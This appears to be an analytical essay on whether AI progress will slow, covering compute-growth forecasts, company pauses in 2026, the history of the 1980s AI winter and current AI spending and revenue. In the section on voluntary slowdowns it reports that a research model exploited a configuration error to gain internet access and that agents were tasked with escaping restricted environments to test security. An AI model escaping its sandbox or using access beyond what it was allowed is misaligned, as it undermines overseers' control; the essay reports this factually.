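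The four-month doubling time is difficult to explain with the model. With a factor of 0.89, it would require research compute to grow about tenfold a year, but laboratories' stocks of chips have been growing about threefold. Something else must have contributed, such as reinforcement learning, better data or AI systems that help with research. WPXI reports METR's estimate, based on internal data and interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI.

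Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left this feedback out, and they say their forecast holds only until self-sustaining AI research begins, if it ever does. If AI assistance explains the recent acceleration and continues to improve, a slowdown in compute growth would do less damage than the table suggests. If the acceleration came from the early stages of reinforcement learning, which needed little compute, it could fade at the same time as compute growth slows, in which case even the table's first row would be too optimistic.

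### What forecasters expect

Nesov expects the slowdown to begin between 2027 and 2029 and to last for decades if AI has not reached certain critical abilities by then. Ord's argument about the rising cost of reinforcement learning points to a similar date.

Even if growth in compute slows on schedule, people may not notice right away. Another reader of *Slowdown After 2028* argued that companies need time to learn how to use new chips well, and that algorithms would keep improving for a while on existing chips. If growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, he would not expect progress to be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. He guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

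Epoch AI's publications seem to conflict. *AI in 2030* expects training compute to stay on trend until 2030, while Edelman and Ho expected growth in compute to slow soon. Part of the difference is that the first forecast is about the size of a training run and the second is about a company's total stock of chips. The rest comes from different views of investors. *AI in 2030* assumes investors will keep paying as long as AI keeps improving, while Edelman and Ho think they will wait for proof at each stage.

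Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and they find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. In the scenario where rapid progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. Based on the table above, AI could complete software tasks of that length even if compute growth halved. But the scenario also requires AI to work with people, remember what it has learned and handle tasks outside software, which are abilities that a time horizon doesn't measure.

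The same report describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. Some groups of forecasters have recently been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts gave AI an even chance of solving 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest tier.

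The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is at the other end of the range and worries that progress will be too fast for anyone to make the resulting systems safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. This suggests he doesn't expect a shortage of chips to slow progress enough.

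### Slowing down by choice

Some companies held back in 2026 for reasons unrelated to a shortage of inputs. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It used the pause to strengthen its security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

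Anthropic made its decision after its chief executive changed his mind. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that companies had to slow down to let safety work catch up. He added that "progress will still seem fast". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

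UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during the pause Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time. The company had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These moves could slow progress for longer than the delay, because they reduce research effort after pretraining restarts.

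A single delay has a limited effect. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the old rate, a time horizon that doubles every four months would be only about a fifth shorter on any later date than it would have been without the pause. Amodei nevertheless called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A recurring delay would lower the growth rate. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one, and wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. If a new generation takes eight months to develop and a 75-day wait adds its full length to each cycle, progress would be about a quarter slower. The actual effect would be smaller, since researchers could still work on new capabilities with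 the previous model.

Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining or can check when it begins. Its author still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The company also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

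This makes it harder to recognise a stall. If the best public models improve more slowly in 2027, the cause might be a shortage of chips, a method that has reached its limit, or a company withholding a better model. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much compute the laboratories had and what they had chosen not to do with it.

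## The AI winter of the 1980s and how far the comparison holds

Investors could stop paying for AI before chips, power or training text run short. In the late 1980s, companies and governments that had spent heavily on AI lost faith in it within a few years. People who expect another winter are usually thinking of that episode. Many accounts also describe an earlier winter in the 1970s and attribute it to a report to the British government's science funding body.

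### Lighthill and the cuts of the 1970s

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's university research, asked Sir James Lighthill, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months on it. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He was much less impressed by research meant to connect the two, which he called building robots, and he found that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers had promised.

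Lighthill thought one general cause was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. One of his examples was theorem proving. In principle, a computer can prove any provable statement in basic logic by working through all possible deductions, but he reported that the explosion quickly cancelled out any benefit from faster computers. Programs worked only when their developers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one type of problem.

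Lighthill made an early version of the argument that harder problems will stall AI, and its record is mixed. He considered machine recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach", yet by 2010 Cireşan and colleagues' plain neural network read handwritten digits almost perfectly. He was right that methods that search through combinations are limited, but neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which does not search that way. His point about theorem proving held up much longer. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra still failed on most of the Erdős conjectures it was given.

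In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. He also pointed out that Lighthill listed many people he had consulted but cited no specific papers. The council's confidence still collapsed. According to an introduction to the online edition of Lighthill's report, the loss of confidence among British academics and funders lasted almost a decade.

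It is less clear that the rest of the world had a winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. American funding became stricter because Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later DARPA), in 1973 from paying for work without a direct military use. Technology's Stories puts more emphasis on broken promises, and says the agency began to cut AI funding once the thinking machines researchers had promised failed to appear.

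According to the National Academies, most federal money for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, so a policy change there could badly hurt the few laboratories that depended on it. But interest in AI kept growing. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than money, so this growth is consistent with severe cuts at a few famous laboratories but not with a general collapse.

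### How an expert system worked

Lighthill had complained that programs succeeded only when they contained detailed human knowledge. In the 1980s, companies commercialised such programs as expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. The best-known example was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

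DEC let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were unique. Somebody had to check that the roughly 90 parts in a typical order would fit and work together, and add any that were missing. DEC had tried several times to automate this with ordinary programs and failed.

R1 kept a description of the order and the partly configured computer in its working memory. On each cycle, it compared every rule with this description, chose one whose conditions all held, and carried out its action. The action changed the description, so different rules applied on the next cycle. McDermott's *The Formative Years* gives an example involving circuit boards. If the next board is a particular kind of terminal interface, has no panel space yet, and would fit into a free set of slots, the program must check whether there is panel space for it. When several rules applied, R1 generally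 preferred the most specific.

A typical order took R1 about 1,000 steps, with an average of three choices at each. That makes 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible paths, a number with 478 digits. R1 needed almost no search because its rules contained enough knowledge to identify a correct choice at every step. Expert systems could therefore avoid the combinatorial explosion, but only where people already knew what to do and could explain it.

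Getting experts to explain what they knew was slow. McDermott's first version of R1 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. To find the rest, he showed R1's output to DEC's specialists, who pointed out mistakes and told him what the program should have done. Five months later R1 had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. In a formal test on 50 orders, R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to correct, and DEC began to use it regularly in January 1980.

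R1/XCon was a commercial success, though estimates of how much it saved vary widely. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of teaching notes from Middlesex University, states that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, and that people believed it saved DEC $25 million a year. Another common estimate is $40 million over six years, which is less than $7 million a year.

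### The cost of adding knowledge

After seven years XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, and DEC had to change about half of them every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed well, but it became so difficult to change that DEC designed a new rule language and started to rewrite the system.

Rules are hard to maintain because each one can affect when others apply. As XCON grew 25-fold, from 250 rules to 6,200, the number of pairs of rules grew more than 600-fold, from about 31,000 to about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, and XCON's designers reduced the problem by grouping rules by subtask, but an engineer who changed a rule still had to work out which others it might affect.

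Expert systems also failed without warning outside their field. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that a typical system focused on one task and often did not state the limits of its knowledge. A program for diagnosing infections could therefore apply its rules to a patient with some other illness and give no sign that anything was wrong. Success in one field also didn't make a system for the next any easier to build. DEC's rules about circuit boards were no use to an oil company, which had to find and interview its own experts.

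R1's success also depended heavily on the choice of problem. McDermott and DEC nearly started with an older line of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott thought that DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if they had started there. Companies that took R1 as evidence of what expert systems could do were generalising from a task of almost ideal size.

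### Lisp machines and two government programmes

Many AI programs of the time were written in Lisp, a language designed for manipulating symbols and lists. It ran slowly on ordinary computers, so companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers with processors designed for it. This market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 because general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to run Lisp well at a much lower price. By the early 1990s most of the Lisp companies had failed.

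Governments were also spending heavily. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would draw logical inferences on many processors at once. By the time it ended in 1992, the project had spent more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) and produced working machines, but it had missed its original goals. Its specialised hardware had the same problem as the Lisp machines, because ordinary computers had improved faster than the project's planners expected.

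The United States answered with DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, this ten-year, billion-dollar effort combined research on chips and computer design with three military projects: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy, and robotic vehicles for the Army. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes the goal as a machine that would carry out ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a human.

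By the late 1980s it was clear that DARPA would not get such a machine. *Strategic Computing Initiative*, an online summary of the programme, says that insiders blamed poor organisation, poor communication and the difficulty of integrating the parts. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the office responsible for the programme and cut its funding. War on the Rocks describes the outcome as a collapse, but an AI planning program that DARPA had supported helped organise transport for the Gulf War in 1991 and, by one account, saved more money than DARPA had ever spent on AI.

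### The warning of 1984

Some researchers had seen trouble coming. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale University chaired a panel on whether expectations were too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing would fail, Japan would abandon its project, every start-up would go bankrupt and nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it very likely.

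Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how it might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. When the groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department, who controlled research money. The technology might then lose its funding, even if it could do useful work, because the work took longer than executives had assumed. A DARPA official had told Schank that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

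John McDermott disagreed. He argued that if some expert systems turned out to be useful, customers whose projects had failed would form more realistic expectations and try again rather than walk away. DARPA's representative, Ron Ohlander, predicted a shake-out among companies but expected government funding to continue and probably increase.

An audience member then asked for examples of successful expert systems from the previous five years, other than R1. McDermott named several, but for those outside DEC he relied on what others had told him and didn't know how much money they saved. This was weak evidence given how much companies were investing.

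Schank's prediction was more accurate than Ohlander's or John McDermott's, but McDermott was partly right about customers. Haigh later described in Communications of the ACM how companies in the 1990s kept using programs that applied encoded rules, but called them "business logic" instead of expert systems. The companies had given up hope of a general machine expert but kept the technique where it worked.

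### What caused the winter

Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999. The decline began before the Lisp machine market collapsed and before Schwartz cut DARPA's spending, so neither event can have started it, although both probably made it worse.

The most obvious cause is the weakness of expert systems themselves. Companies found them expensive to build and maintain, and harder to improve as they grew. This would have limited the industry even if investors had been more patient. Existing systems could still be useful, as XCON shows.

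The hardware market collapsed largely for separate reasons. Workstations would have displaced Lisp machines even if expert systems had been thriving, because they did the same job for less money. But investors had treated the makers of Lisp machines as a leading part of the AI industry, so when those companies failed, the whole field's reputation suffered.

Finally, funders had expected far too much. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the boom as a bubble inflated by government money. Programmes that aimed to build human-like machines within ten years were almost bound to disappoint their funders. A programme with more modest goals might have survived with the same technical results.

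None of these causes was a shortage of computing power. Computers became faster and cheaper throughout the period, and cheap computing destroyed the Lisp machine business. Expert systems gained little from the extra speed because they were limited by their number of rules, and each rule took a person time to write. The 1980s therefore show that AI can lose funding while hardware is still improving, if the leading method cannot turn better hardware into better results.

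### Research that continued

Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared from universities or that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, so there were fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers.

Neural networks kept advancing through the AI winter. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their influential paper on backpropagation in 1986, the year that conference attendance peaked. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a convolutional network that read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Training took about three days on a Sun workstation, the kind of general-purpose computer that had just driven Lisp machines out of the market. The LSTM followed in 1997, while attendance was still falling. Statistical speech recognition and chess programs also improved during these years.

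Today's AI uses a method that spread and matured during an AI winter. Its developers needed little money because one researcher with a workstation could run a leading experiment. A modern laboratory's training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it cannot work that way.

### Does more input still buy more performance?

The comparison is weakest on how systems are improved. Adding rules to XCON helped it configure one company's computers but made the program harder to change. Larger training runs have improved language models across many subjects at once, and scaling laws have described the improvement in loss over a very wide range of scales. Developers also train a new model, often within a few months, instead of repairing the old one rule by rule.

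However, something like the old difficulty with experts has returned, as AI laboratories now pay large sums for specialists to write training problems and mark answers. If Toby Ord is right that reinforcement learning produces narrower gains, laboratories may need new experts and new ways of checking answers for each profession. Their costs would then resemble those of an expert systems company, which had to start again with every customer. So far the evidence for this is limited.

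Like expert systems, today's models can also give wrong answers confidently when they lack the relevant information. But they can do useful work far outside any single speciality, and their scores on general tests were still rising quickly in September 2026.

### Who pays

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to changes in government policy. A few laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had not produced anything with obvious commercial value. The first two are true again, but AI has now produced things with obvious commercial value.

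Most of the money now comes from companies. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four planned to increase their capital spending by 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have since raised their plans. At $725 billion a year, the four companies spend Strategic Computing's ten-year budget, adjusted for inflation, in less than two days. Some of this spending is not for AI, since the same data centres also run search engines, online shops and ordinary cloud services.

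A single official like Schwartz could not cut off funding on this scale. But four boards of directors might make similar decisions at the same time, since they watch the same competitors and answer to many of the same shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on investors who expect rapid growth. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation well above its March valuation of $852 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*.

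### What customers spend and what they gain

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It shows fast growth sooner than yearly accounts do, but it assumes that no customer leaves. None of the three figures cited here is audited. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure for that year. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on a single unnamed source.

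The adoption figures in the table come from surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey in *The state of AI in 2026*, and from American census data in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion (2025) | Near $70 billion (September 2026) | Unaudited; latest figure from unnamed sources |
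| Anthropic's annualised revenue | | Over $65 billion (July 2026) | Unaudited; one unnamed source |
| Capital spending of the four companies | $410 billion (2025) | About $725 billion (2026) | Latest figure is a plan |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | Survey |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | Survey |
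| American firms using AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later) | Census survey |

Nothing in the 1980s matched the sums in the first two rows. In 1985 companies around the world spent a little over $1 billion on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. If the reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in more than that every week.

The most worrying number for investors is the share of companies that could attribute any change in profit before interest and taxes to AI. It stayed at 37% over a year in which AI spending and use rose considerably. In Schank's account, an AI winter begins with this kind of disappointment.

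The figure is also easy to misread. It counts how many companies notice an effect, not how large the effect is, so it wouldn't change if a company's savings rose from $1 million to $100 million. Competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers, in which case AI could be very useful without raising anyone's profit. Companies still introducing agents are also paying for the change before they benefit from it.

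Research on programmers suggests another reason. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If testing, approval and finding customers take as long as before, faster coding mostly means that more code waits for those steps. Companies may learn to remove these bottlenecks, as McDermott expected disappointed users of expert systems to learn, or they may decide that the extra code is not worth paying for.

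### How far spending runs ahead of revenue

The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is more than five times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about $135 billion. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a data centre earns money for years. If buildings and equipment last six years on average, the four companies' spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $190 billion a year over that period. That is still more than the two laboratories' combined revenue, and the laboratories also have to pay staff and other suppliers. But the four companies have many other customers, and their own large businesses use the same computers.

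Whether the gap is closing depends on which report of OpenAI's revenue is correct. In 2025 the four companies' capital spending was about 20 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. The Axios figure of $70 billion lowers the ratio to about ten. But six weeks earlier, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) put revenue at just over $40 billion, which would make the ratio 18. A $30 billion rise in six weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may be counting different things.

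### The case that the comparison holds

A new winter could begin even while AI was still improving, if investors concluded that it was improving too slowly to justify AI companies' valuations. OpenAI's proposed valuation is 20 to 35 times its annualised revenue, depending on the revenue estimate, so people who buy shares at that price are paying for years of further growth. If the share of customers who see a profit from AI stays at 37%, some of the others will eventually cut their AI budgets.

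The laboratories could not easily keep expanding on their own income. Vladimir Nesov estimates that a frontier training system in 2028 will cost about $140 billion, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue. Without outside money, the laboratories would have to buy smaller systems. If Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model is right, slower growth in compute would then slow technical progress in proportion, confirming investors' fears and disappointing them further.

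Lisp machine makers failed because customers could get the same work done more cheaply elsewhere. AI progress could also stall for this reason. The cost of running a model of any given ability falls quickly, and anyone can download an open-weight model. If last year's level of ability is enough for most customers, the laboratories that pay for each advance may be unable to recover its cost. They would then run out of money for further advances, even though AI would be more useful and widespread than ever.

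Research would probably suffer along with business in another bust. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the expert systems boom with the current one and notes that commercial prospects drive the booms, but the busts also reduce research funding. A funding cut would matter more now than in 1987, since today's most important experiments need equipment that few universities can afford.

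### The case that it fails

The 1980s boom rested on a few successful systems and a lot of hope. When the AAAI audience asked for examples, the panel struggled to provide them. Today's AI companies have customers who pay tens of billions of dollars a year, and demand has sometimes exceeded supply. According to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026), Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year, but that its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which amounts to tripling in three months. A company growing that fast has too few chips, whereas the usual sign of a bubble is unwanted capacity.

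The technical cause of the earlier winter is also absent today. Investors in 1987 had good reason to think that spending another billion dollars on rule-based systems would achieve little, and no comparable evidence exists about neural networks. If funding fell, a company that kept training could still expect better models, which would give investors a reason to return.

The main buyers of chips are also better protected. Symbolics sold little except Lisp machines, so it could not survive without that market. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta earned large profits before the AI boom and can absorb heavy losses on data centres. Their graphics processors can run almost any neural network, including designs not yet invented, and would still do so after a crash. Computing time might even become cheaper for researchers, because owners would rather rent out idle chips at a low price than earn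 nothing.

A complete stall is unlikely even if the investment case for a winter proves correct, because cheaper chips would keep compute growing after spending levelled off. A sharp fall in spending would be worse. If spending on new chips halved, a laboratory would need about two years of price improvements, at Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold a year, to buy as much computing power as before, and its largest training runs might stop growing for that long.
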